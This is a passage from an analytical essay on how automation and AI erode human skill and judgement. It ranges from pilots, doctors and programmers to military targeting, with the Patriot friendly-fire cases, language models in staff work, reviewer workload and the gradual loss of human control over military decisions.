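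Hand-eye skills last longest, provided that people learned them well. Keeping track of a changing situation and working out what has gone wrong seem more fragile. The pilots were weak at both, and the gap among the programmers was largest in debugging. The reasons probably differ, since many of the pilots had gone years without practice and the programmers had only just started using the library.

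A pilot's thinking skills can decline seriously after four months without any practice. There is no comparable figure for people who work alongside AI every day. The Polish study might provide one of three months, but only if its doctors had really lost skill. The 15-minute experiments measured missed practice and reduced effort, so they provide little evidence of how fast an established skill decays.

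Little is known about whether lost skills return. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the easiest harm of this kind to reverse, because people can resume the practice they gave up. It should also be the easiest to detect, since there are earlier results to compare with. This is reasonable, but none of these studies measured how much skill people regained by practising again after losing it. The Norwegian doctors had no measurable loss, so their recovery could not be measured.

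Novices are probably at greater risk than experts. The clearest randomised evidence of harm comes from people who were learning something new, though some had other relevant experience. An expert who relies on AI can still draw on years of practice without it. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold for pilots who do less of it in training. But experts also have more skill to lose. In Poland, the centre with the highest detection rate had the largest fall, from about 40 to 28 per cent, though an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway.

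Bainbridge's worry about the next generation remains almost untested. Testing it would require a years-long study of people who have only ever worked with AI, with regular tests of how they perform without it. Orzeszko and colleagues come closest to such a study, and their results from six doctors suggest the opposite of what Bainbridge feared.

### When a lost skill does not matter

Few people regret losing the ability to extract a square root by hand. Bainbridge accepted that machines should do some jobs entirely. If a fault becomes dangerous within seconds, no operator can react in time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine can stop it. Losing manual control skills does little harm in such cases.

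Where people sometimes have to work without the machine, the loss has to be weighed against the gain. Suppose that AI lets doctors find adenomas in *G* more patients per 100 than before, but that on days without it they find them in *L* fewer. If AI is available for a share *p* of examinations, patients are better off on average when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors working without AI suffer the full 6-point loss seen in Poland, AI would need to be available for more than 43 per cent of examinations for the gain to outweigh the loss. If the real gain were only 2 points, the threshold would be 75 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in them may have become worse than usual at working without AI.

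The formula assumes that the machine is unavailable on ordinary days, but in the plants Bainbridge described, it was unavailable on the worst days. When the 747's airspeed readings failed throughout the cockpit, the pilots had to fly on their own judgement. An average over all flights would hide the danger of such failures because they are rare, even though a single one can be fatal.

Some skills also matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a pupil who never understands them will struggle with algebra. A programmer may no longer need to remember a library's exact commands, but still need to know what the library does to notice when the AI misuses it.

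The formula also leaves out the case where the machine is running but wrong. If software labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, the label looks the same as a correct one. To reject it, an analyst has to be able to read the picture, which is the skill the software replaced. Losing a skill matters less when mistakes are minor and soon obvious. A driver who can no longer read a map, for example, usually loses only a few minutes to a faulty navigation system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person was before, even if the person alone has become less so. An organisation may sensibly accept that trade, but if its staff can no longer do the task themselves, it should not count their approval as a check on the machine.

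## Can soldiers lose professional and moral judgement?

The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers measured technical skills, but judgement about the use of force also has a moral side. In 2004 Paul Scharre, who later led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, was on the Afghan border with a US Army sniper team when a girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters, which technically made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, then or afterwards. Hovd (2023) retells the story in *Tools of war and virtue* to ask whether working with AI could change people so much that they would no longer react this way.

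Moral deskilling is the loss of the practised ability to notice, weigh and act on moral considerations. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known argument that it threatens armed forces.

### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave through practice. Someone who has told the truth in many situations learns whom to tell, when and how. Vallor calls this know-how a moral skill. Virtue also requires people to use the skill reliably and for the right reasons, but they can't be virtuous without it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

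1. Moral judgement about force is a skill that people acquire through repeated practice, by learning from mistakes and from others who already have the skill.
2. This practice requires real decisions about whom to attack, when and with how much force.
3. Automated systems take over those decisions, or leave people only to approve or veto them.
4. Unless soldiers get the practice elsewhere, newcomers will therefore not acquire the skill and experienced soldiers will lose it.

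Vallor doesn't think keeping a person on the loop solves the problem. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack while watching dozens or hundreds of drones, and could have less discretion than an air traffic controller. Supervisors also need experience making the kind of decisions they overrule. If only machines make those decisions, an army will eventually run out of qualified supervisors. This extends Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of plant operators to moral judgement.

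Vallor holds that the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions and killed fewer civilians. She compares it to a world in which factories make everything and nobody can make a beautiful object by hand. Moral skill also helps distinguish soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, and helps them return to civilian society. A civilian who survived because a machine made a better decision would probably accept that loss. But Vallor's point about supervisors holds even if the skill has no value in itself, since an army that relies on people to catch a machine's errors needs people who can recognise them.

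### Does moral judgement need practice in war?

Hovd mainly objects to the claim that practice has to be real. In 2013 Vallor called it "highly questionable" whether simulations could produce genuine virtue. In a 2015 article that Hovd quotes, she went further, writing that people can acquire military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. Hovd replies that this would make military courage different from ordinary courage. If it is the same virtue in a new setting, a decent person who joins the army already has most of what is needed and has to learn how to apply it.

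Hovd uses the example of Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson realised what was happening and landed between the advancing soldiers and some fleeing villagers. He had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism in the American South, and had been a boy scout and active in a church. These experiences probably prepared him for that day at least as much as the war did, since the soldiers he confronted were in the same war and had not learned restraint from it.

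War can also damage soldiers' character, which it is supposed to train. *A Taste of Armageddon*, a paper in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, treats moral injury, the psychological harm people can suffer from killing in combat, as a form of character deterioration. If that is right, taking some decisions away from soldiers might protect their moral judgement.

Hovd adds that most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so any virtue they have must come largely from elsewhere. And if only war could teach people to judge military conduct, a civilian legislature would have no basis for overseeing its army.

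These objections defeat the strong claim that only war teaches military virtue, but not a weaker version of Vallor's argument. Thompson did not need special training to recognise a massacre, and Scharre's team did not need any to spare a child. But an officer deciding whether a strike on a command post would cause excessive harm to the family next door must know what the bomb does to a neighbouring wall, how reliable the intelligence is and what would happen if the attack waited until morning. Officers can keep their consciences and still lose, or never gain, the professional knowledge needed for such a decision.

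### Does automation take the practice away?

Whether soldiers lose judgement depends on the system they use. A Ukrainian drone pilot who picks out a vehicle on live video judges every target, even if software flies the last few hundred metres. That may be better practice at judging targets than firing artillery at coordinates someone else supplied. An officer who approves a person as a target every 20 seconds, as Israeli sources described, learns little from these decisions because there is no time to examine each case and often no way to find out who the person was.

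Vallor accepts that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. She also notes that armies can cause deskilling without machines, by replacing moral reasoning with legal templates and decision trees. She gave little weight to the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, partly because it was due to expire after ten years, but the Pentagon renewed it in 2023. The directive still doesn't guarantee anyone regular practice in judging individual targets, because limits set in advance can satisfy it.

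No published study appears to have measured soldiers' moral judgement before and after they began working with AI. Kahn and colleagues measured how often West Point cadets followed wrong advice, but only in a single session. Researchers have also observed air-defence crews in tests and investigated their accidents. The evidence that skills fade or fail to develop comes from civilians doing tasks such as navigating, finding growths in the bowel and fixing code. The claim that soldiers' moral judgement decays in the same way rests on analogy. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls moral deskilling "a tangible threat", arguing that military virtues come from repetition on the job and that autonomous weapons will lead soldiers to make less effort. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, which is based on Vallor's premises.

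Hovd offers a different account, in which new technology can make an army worse at acting on what its soldiers know, even if their characters don't change. Similarly, a champion skier from the 1970s would do badly in a race today without having lost any ability, because skis and waxes have changed. Hovd doesn't mind if moral knowledge moves from people into procedures and design, as long as the institution still has it. The school in Minab fits this account well, since an analyst's correct reading of the pictures never reached the people who planned the strike.

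### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented military case concerns professional judgement and involves Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

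Engineers had based the logic of Patriot's automatic mode on Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode against ordinary air threats. After Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army began to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

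In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the crew. The crew sent the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide, and it fired. The Patriot missile killed both men on board the Tornado. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

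The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show.
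- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring unit and a poor picture of the airspace.
- Crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised against generic threats, with little training in spotting false alarms.

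If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and the American investigation found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After this, commanders wanted a chance to check again before Patriot fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The Patriot missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan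 White.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, because in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 case. The public summary gave no details, so it is hard to say who is right. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database.

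In a third incident, a crew had left its Patriot on automatic while taking cover, so nobody was at the controls when the system targeted an American F-16 as an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The jet fired on the Patriot's radar.

### What the crews had not learned

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory to explain it. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

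Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix this, and crews were not warned about it in training. Crews still believed that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. The Army's own board criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

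The British summary describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", which is consistent with Hawley's complaint about what counted as full training. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he distinguishes training from expertise, the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation. Reaching even a basic professional level of expertise takes several years of full-time work, and the Army usually moved people on before then. Hawley concludes that an automated system in effect runs by itself when its crew lacks the training to supervise it.

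The Patriot crews had mostly never acquired the expertise they lacked, because the Army treated automation as a reason to ask less of them. That supports Vallor's claim that supervising a machine takes expertise that supervision alone doesn't build. It also supports Hovd, because the decisive failures were institutional. But it isn't evidence of moral decline, since the crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was about to be hit and couldn't weigh the life of a pilot it didn't know was there. The case also can't show how many deaths better crews would have prevented, because even an expert would have faced a silent Tornado and had a poor radio link.

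The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops Patriot from firing without an operator's explicit consent, and began to train crews on false tracks. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes recurred in tests when events didn't go as planned. A Patriot may also have been involved on 1 March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces accidentally shot down three American F-15s without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says most observers suspected a Patriot, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

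### Can training replace the lost practice?

Armies already rely on training to prepare people for decisions that most of them will never face in peacetime. Hawley's team tried to demonstrate better training for Patriot crews, using expert instructors and deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases. A trial with members of a working unit had positive results. The Army then bought more training equipment but did little to change how it taught, which Hawley considered more important. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in difficult firing decisions that Army researchers developed and validated for less experienced crews.

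This is fairly good evidence that armies can teach the professional part of judgement without a war. But Hawley warns that simulators rarely prepare people for extreme situations, when a person most needs to step in. Vallor's doubt about moral gravity is harder to answer. A trainee who wrongly shoots down a simulated airliner has killed nobody, and may not feel much about it. But pilots also survive simulator crashes, and airlines still find the practice worth paying for. It is unknown whether people who practise moral decisions in a simulator decide better in war.

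### Saving judgement for harder decisions

Another reply to Vallor is that AI could take over routine work and leave people more attention for the decisions that matter most. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) develop this idea for systems that nobody can fully see into. They treat judgement as a finite resource that is used up by tiredness, stress and overload, and restored by rest.

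Wood and Rebera give the example of a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened a second front. By default, she should not use an opaque system. If she expects to run out of judgement before making all the important decisions, and neither her colleagues nor more transparent software can help, she may delegate a limited task to it, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of her remaining judgement that runs from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated a task should end the day close to 0, because otherwise she delegated too much.

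They offer this rule to protect against deskilling, since people who delegate only when they must will keep practising. But nobody can read such a meter, and exhausted people often misjudge how exhausted they are. A commander who plans to finish near 0 also has nothing left for a surprise at midnight. The rule also depends on the commander choosing each time whether to use the system, whereas software like Maven is part of a headquarters' daily work.

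Wood and Rebera themselves also worry that if one system always saves the most effort, commanders will always delegate the same task first and lose that skill. For example, a commander might have five tasks and be overloaded on 50 days out of 150. If she rotates which task she delegates, the machine does each one on 10 days. If she always delegates checking images, she misses 50 days of practice at it, perhaps including several weeks in a row during a long battle. The task that takes the most effort may well require the most skill, including the skill she would need to notice the machine's mistakes.

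They admit that there is no "surefire method" for preventing this, partly because it makes sense to delegate whatever frees up the most judgement. They hope that commanders will reflect on which of their abilities are fading, and that losing some technical skills may leave room to develop moral ones. But people often can't feel this loss, so self-reflection is a weak safeguard. Moral skill also can't fully replace technical skill, because a commander of excellent character who can no longer read an aerial photograph can't tell whether a building in it is a school.

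### Language models in staff work

Military staffs now use language models to draft plans, summarise documents and suggest options. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises with officers at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a war game about the Pacific, the instructors discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier exercises. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound, but after half an hour the players noticed that it ignored limits on resources. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan had anchored the team's thinking, and say the team nearly lost the game as a result. Making the team wait before consulting AI was evidently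 not enough, though it is unclear how far the players had developed their own plan before they asked.

In the other exercise, new Army strategists had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyberattack. They settled on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan first suggested, so they did not simply defer to it. But neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models work, arguing that the models can't come up with a consideration that nothing in the prompt or the data prepares them for. One omission by a model that is now well out of date is weak evidence for that claim. The instructor had also noticed students leaving out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news, so Donovan probably didn't create this gap in their knowledge, though it failed to fill it.

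Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It shows officers deferring to a machine for an afternoon, but not whether the officers became worse at planning, because nobody tested them without the machine before and after that afternoon.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to be collecting that information either. In March 2026 Defense One found "scant evidence" that it was taking steps to keep users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior official who had worked on AI in combat suggested that such measures might have been neglected in the hurry to deploy the models, and guessed that the companies had at most one or two people on site to help users. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, said people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way", and must stay able to criticise its output. The research Defense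 One cites, including the study of cognitive surrender, tested civilians over short periods and did not track their skills over time.

The effects may be greatest among officers who have not yet learned to do staff work unaided. A captain who writes an assessment of whether to attack a bridge informs the commander and learns to weigh evidence, notice what is missing and defend a conclusion. If a language model writes the first draft, the commander may get a better document, but the captain may learn less. The commander may also find it harder to tell from the text how well the captain understands the problem. Morteza Dehghani, who helped study how language models make writing more uniform, told Defense One that using them "washes away signals about who the author is".

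Wilcox and Metcalf predict that people who come to depend on AI will become worse at critical and creative thinking. The trial in which programmers learned less with an AI assistant and the school trial in Turkey make this plausible for young officers. But no published study appears to have compared officers who learned staff work with AI to officers who learned it without. The first officers to have had a chatbot throughout their training are still junior, and most won't command large units for another decade or more.

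## Which pressures inside armed forces shrink the human part?

How much judgement officers exercise also depends on their organisation. Under pressure, an armed force can shorten reviews, send officers more targets and assign fewer people to share the work, while still requiring a person to approve each strike.

### When checking costs time

If an enemy rocket launcher drives off 20 minutes after firing, an army that needs 12 minutes to find it and 10 to check the target will be too late. Cutting the check to five minutes would let the army hit the launcher, but if the enemy then learns to leave after 15 minutes, even that check is too long. The commander can count the launchers that escaped during long checks far more easily than the lorries those checks saved from being hit by mistake, because nothing happened to the lorries.

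American policy openly rewards speed. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably AI does what people intend). He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and has created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off.

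Most of this concerns how fast the department adopts software, not how fast an officer approves a strike. But Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on the "operational cycle-time" of seven priority projects, one of which develops AI agents for decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use the systems and on their "mission impact", which could include mistakes that reviewers caught, though the strategy doesn't mention them. Officials judged on these measures have much more reason to shorten a review than to lengthen one.

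The 30-day rule may also make reviewers less effective. An officer who has worked with one model for six months has some idea of where it goes wrong, but part of that knowledge may be out of date when the next model arrives.

### The case for moving faster

In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (2026), published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Silver, Sick and colleagues, four serving officers, argue that an army gains an advantage by deciding faster than its opponent, an idea they take from John Boyd's account of air combat. They think AI could cut planning from days to hours, because staff now spend much of their time merging reports, making slides and typing up orders. AI could also suggest more plans than a small team would think of, and play the enemy in war games. They see people's habits as the main obstacle, and conclude that human judgement still has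 a role but "must not become a brake on progress".

Delay does lead to deaths, for example when a staff checks a launcher so thoroughly that it has time to fire its rockets again. Silver and colleagues also tell planners to resist overreliance on the machine and to filter its options through their own judgement.

But most of the savings they describe come from gathering, formatting and drafting, and an army could make those savings without shortening the judgement itself. The argument from air combat is also much stronger when the target is a launcher about to move than when it is a house that will still be there tomorrow. Silver and colleagues explicitly leave out ethics, trust and the weaknesses an enemy could exploit, so they cannot tell when resistance to AI is useful. One of their examples of resistance is a general who distrusts AI products and demands laborious staff work instead.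 Whether that general is stubborn or right depends on how good the products are.

### More targets for the same reviewers

The time available for each target is simple to work out:

time per target = reviewers × hours worked ÷ targets

Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day. With 160 target nominations a day, they have 30 minutes for each. If new software raises that to 800, the time falls to six minutes unless their headquarters finds 40 more reviewers or leaves 640 nominations unexamined. Finding reviewers takes months, and leaving nominations unexamined can look like leaving the enemy alone.

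The US Army has had the goal of helping a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", according to a study of Maven, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. A commander who made all of them alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. A team of 20, the size that matched the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003, could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. This was a goal, and many tactical decisions matter less than a strike, but that pace would leave little time for anyone to double-check a decision.

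Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that the tenfold and fivefold gains Katrina Manson described took American forces from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000. The 5,000 figure is probably closer to a maximum than a typical daily total, since strikes in the Iran war averaged about 340 a day.

The number of reviewers doesn't seem to have grown in the same way. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon did not expand its testing, workforce or legal capacity to match. Maven has grown from over 20,000 users in May 2025 to perhaps 80,000 by CSIS's estimate, but new users may nominate targets as easily as they check them.

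### Cutting the people who check

When software saves staff time, a headquarters may be tempted to cut posts. If it does so because it expects savings, it may lose the experienced people who could have told whether the savings were real. Emelia Probasco, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, examined what AI could do to military judgement in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). Probasco does not oppose the technology; a month earlier, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, had written about AI's "untapped role" in military decisions.

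Hurried review can also make reviewers look unnecessary. In the earlier invented example, the careful reviewer rejected 105 of 1,000 nominations and the hurried one only 19. A manager who sees that reviewers approve 98 per cent of nominations may conclude that they add little. If the manager halves the team of ten, the time for each nomination falls from six minutes to three, and the approval rate will probably rise again.

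The best-documented cuts are at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises forces on avoiding civilian harm. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) takes this from an unreleased Pentagon report. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

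The cuts seem to have been made for reasons of policy, not because AI replaced people. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, connects them to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality" and reports that the administration also broadened the categories of targets and fired inspectors general. The software was apparently meant to help the staff who stayed. Whatever the cause, the staff have less capacity to check, but a more realistic estimate of what AI can save would not have prevented these cuts.

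A shortage of people can become an argument for more AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a shrinking Pentagon could end up with too few people to work as it used to and without the AI it needs to work differently. That is a fair concern for contracts and maintenance, but in targeting, software could replace the people who would have checked it.

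There is little sign yet that AI is replacing staff officers in general. The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder. Yet Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that you wouldn't know from the Pentagon that a revolution in office work was under way. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) warns that military automation can create unmanageable administrative complexity, which would offset some of the savings. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), an essay carried by American University's website and Asia Times, is more hopeful. It expects planning teams to shrink but to spend the time they save on "what if" questions. That will depend on whether their headquarters lets them keep the time.

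### Who makes the real choice

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as software takes over more of the work, influence moves "upstream" to the people who design, program and authorise it. The operator keeps the authority to decide, but the software has already ranked and narrowed the options.

Suppose the ten reviewers with 800 nominations ask for help, and an engineer adds a rule that any nomination scoring above 95 needs only a one-minute check. If 500 nominations qualify, the reviewers can spend over 14 minutes on each of the other 300. This is a sensible way to manage the work, and the officers still sign all 800 approvals. But the cutoff now determines which houses anyone studies closely, and the engineer may think of it as a workload setting rather than a decision about the use of force.

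Military doctrine has rules for who may decide and how commanders delegate authority, but Talbert (2026) points out in *The Triage Trap* that it has none for how software determines which options reach the commander. Silver and colleagues, who favour the change, also expect AI to increasingly shape how staff frame problems and which options they see.

Making a decision earlier can improve it. An engineer and a lawyer with three weeks to choose a threshold can consider more than an officer with one minute, as Wood's argument for limits set in advance suggests. The danger is that the people who set the threshold don't realise what they are deciding, while the officer who relies on it assumes they decided carefully.

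Formal rules can hide how much the human role is shrinking. Annett and Giordano write that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all engagements, but it only requires that systems be designed to allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. If defence scholars read the directive that way, busy officers may also overestimate how much it protects their role.

### Blaming the nearest person

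A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not on this aircraft. American news reports mostly led with the pilots' confusion. The autopilot had worked as certified by handing over control when it lost its readings, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially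 have failed.

Software that shows an officer a nominated target and a "reject" button can work as designed while leaving the officer to take the blame for a mistaken strike. If the officer has three minutes to decide and approves a strike on the wrong house, an investigator will find a signed, timed approval and an unused "reject" button. The threshold an engineer set and the staff cuts a manager made are harder to find. The case of the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the Patriot shoot-down of the F/A-18 fits this pattern fairly well.

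Blame can shrink the human part further. An armed force that punishes or retrains one officer may think it has dealt with the problem and leave the queue as it was. Officers may also learn that agreeing with the software is safer, since an officer who wrongly overrules it takes the blame alone. But fear of blame could equally make officers more careful, and Elish has no evidence on targeting staff.

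The nearest person does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its maker. Elish notes that investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public, and that the technicians could not have seen the error on their screens. Officials have blamed the Minab strike more on old data, and later on staff who relied too much on AI, than on any single officer.

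### Losing influence without deciding to

These steps can all happen without anyone wanting to remove people from the decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that whole societies could lose influence to AI in this way because competition keeps rewarding those who rely on it more. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument to armed forces in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They write that leaders in an arms race compare people with faster and perhaps cheaper machines, until keeping the people seems irresponsible. Operations then become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. They warn that each loss may be so small that nobody notices before people have given up their authority.

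The shift to AI may also become hard to reverse. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), once AI sets the pace, an organisation needs more AI just to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. In the example of the ten reviewers, faster software brought more nominations, which shortened the checks. Shorter checks made the reviewers look dispensable, and a smaller team needed more help from software. With only five reviewers left, restoring the 30-minute check would require either 50 reviewers for the 800 nominations or far fewer targets.

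Fujimoto and Benz use the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers showed five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov distrusted the system and reported the warning as a false alarm. It later emerged that satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Someone measuring how quickly the military moved from warning to response would have counted Petrov's judgement as a delay.

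~~~

~~~

Fujimoto and Benz go too far when they say leaders will "inevitably" choose machines, and they offer no measurements from any armed force. They accept that the idea still needs a formal definition, and suggest tracking human influence to catch a decline early. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves the outcome more open. It predicts that war will make leaders more willing to give AI risky permissions, but says AI could also strengthen institutions, for example by improving records, if it supports human oversight instead of replacing it.

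The American case is also more deliberate than the theory suggests. Hegseth openly decided that slowness was the greater risk, and he overruled officers who disagreed about civilian protection. But probably nobody decides on the result several steps later, such as having three minutes to review a house as a target.

### What pushes the other way

Commanders want weapons and software that behave predictably, because a system that fails in battle endangers their own troops and plans. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody knows how it fails, and then bypass it. Even officials who favour rapid adoption worry about dependence. Defense One (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said his main concern about Anthropic was that users might rely too much on a single tool that a rogue developer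 could tamper with. More suppliers would reduce that risk but would not give human reviewers more time.

Legal advisers can refuse to clear a target. A commander can usually overrule them, but may not want to explain later why the strike went ahead against legal advice. This check weakens as the caseload grows, because a lawyer with 800 files, like any other reviewer, has little time for each one.

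Adoption is also slower than the speeches suggest. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. Such delays give armed forces time to train reviewers, but they probably slow drones more than software like Maven, which can spread by adding user accounts.

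Failures can force armed forces to reverse cuts. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the backlash over civilian deaths may bring back part of the programme. *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (Raw Story, 2026), citing *The Atlantic*, says the Pentagon may restore as many as half of the roles Hegseth cut. Rebuilding expertise will take longer than restoring posts. The civilian protection centre opened in 2023, and an official told Turse that it was only "hitting its stride" in late 2024, shortly before it lost most of its staff.

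## Would less human judgement make war less harmful?

A person who has 20 seconds or even three minutes to check a target may add little to the software's assessment. People under fire can also make worse judgements than a machine would. Some researchers conclude that armed forces would kill fewer civilians if they left certain decisions to machines.

### Arkin's case for machines

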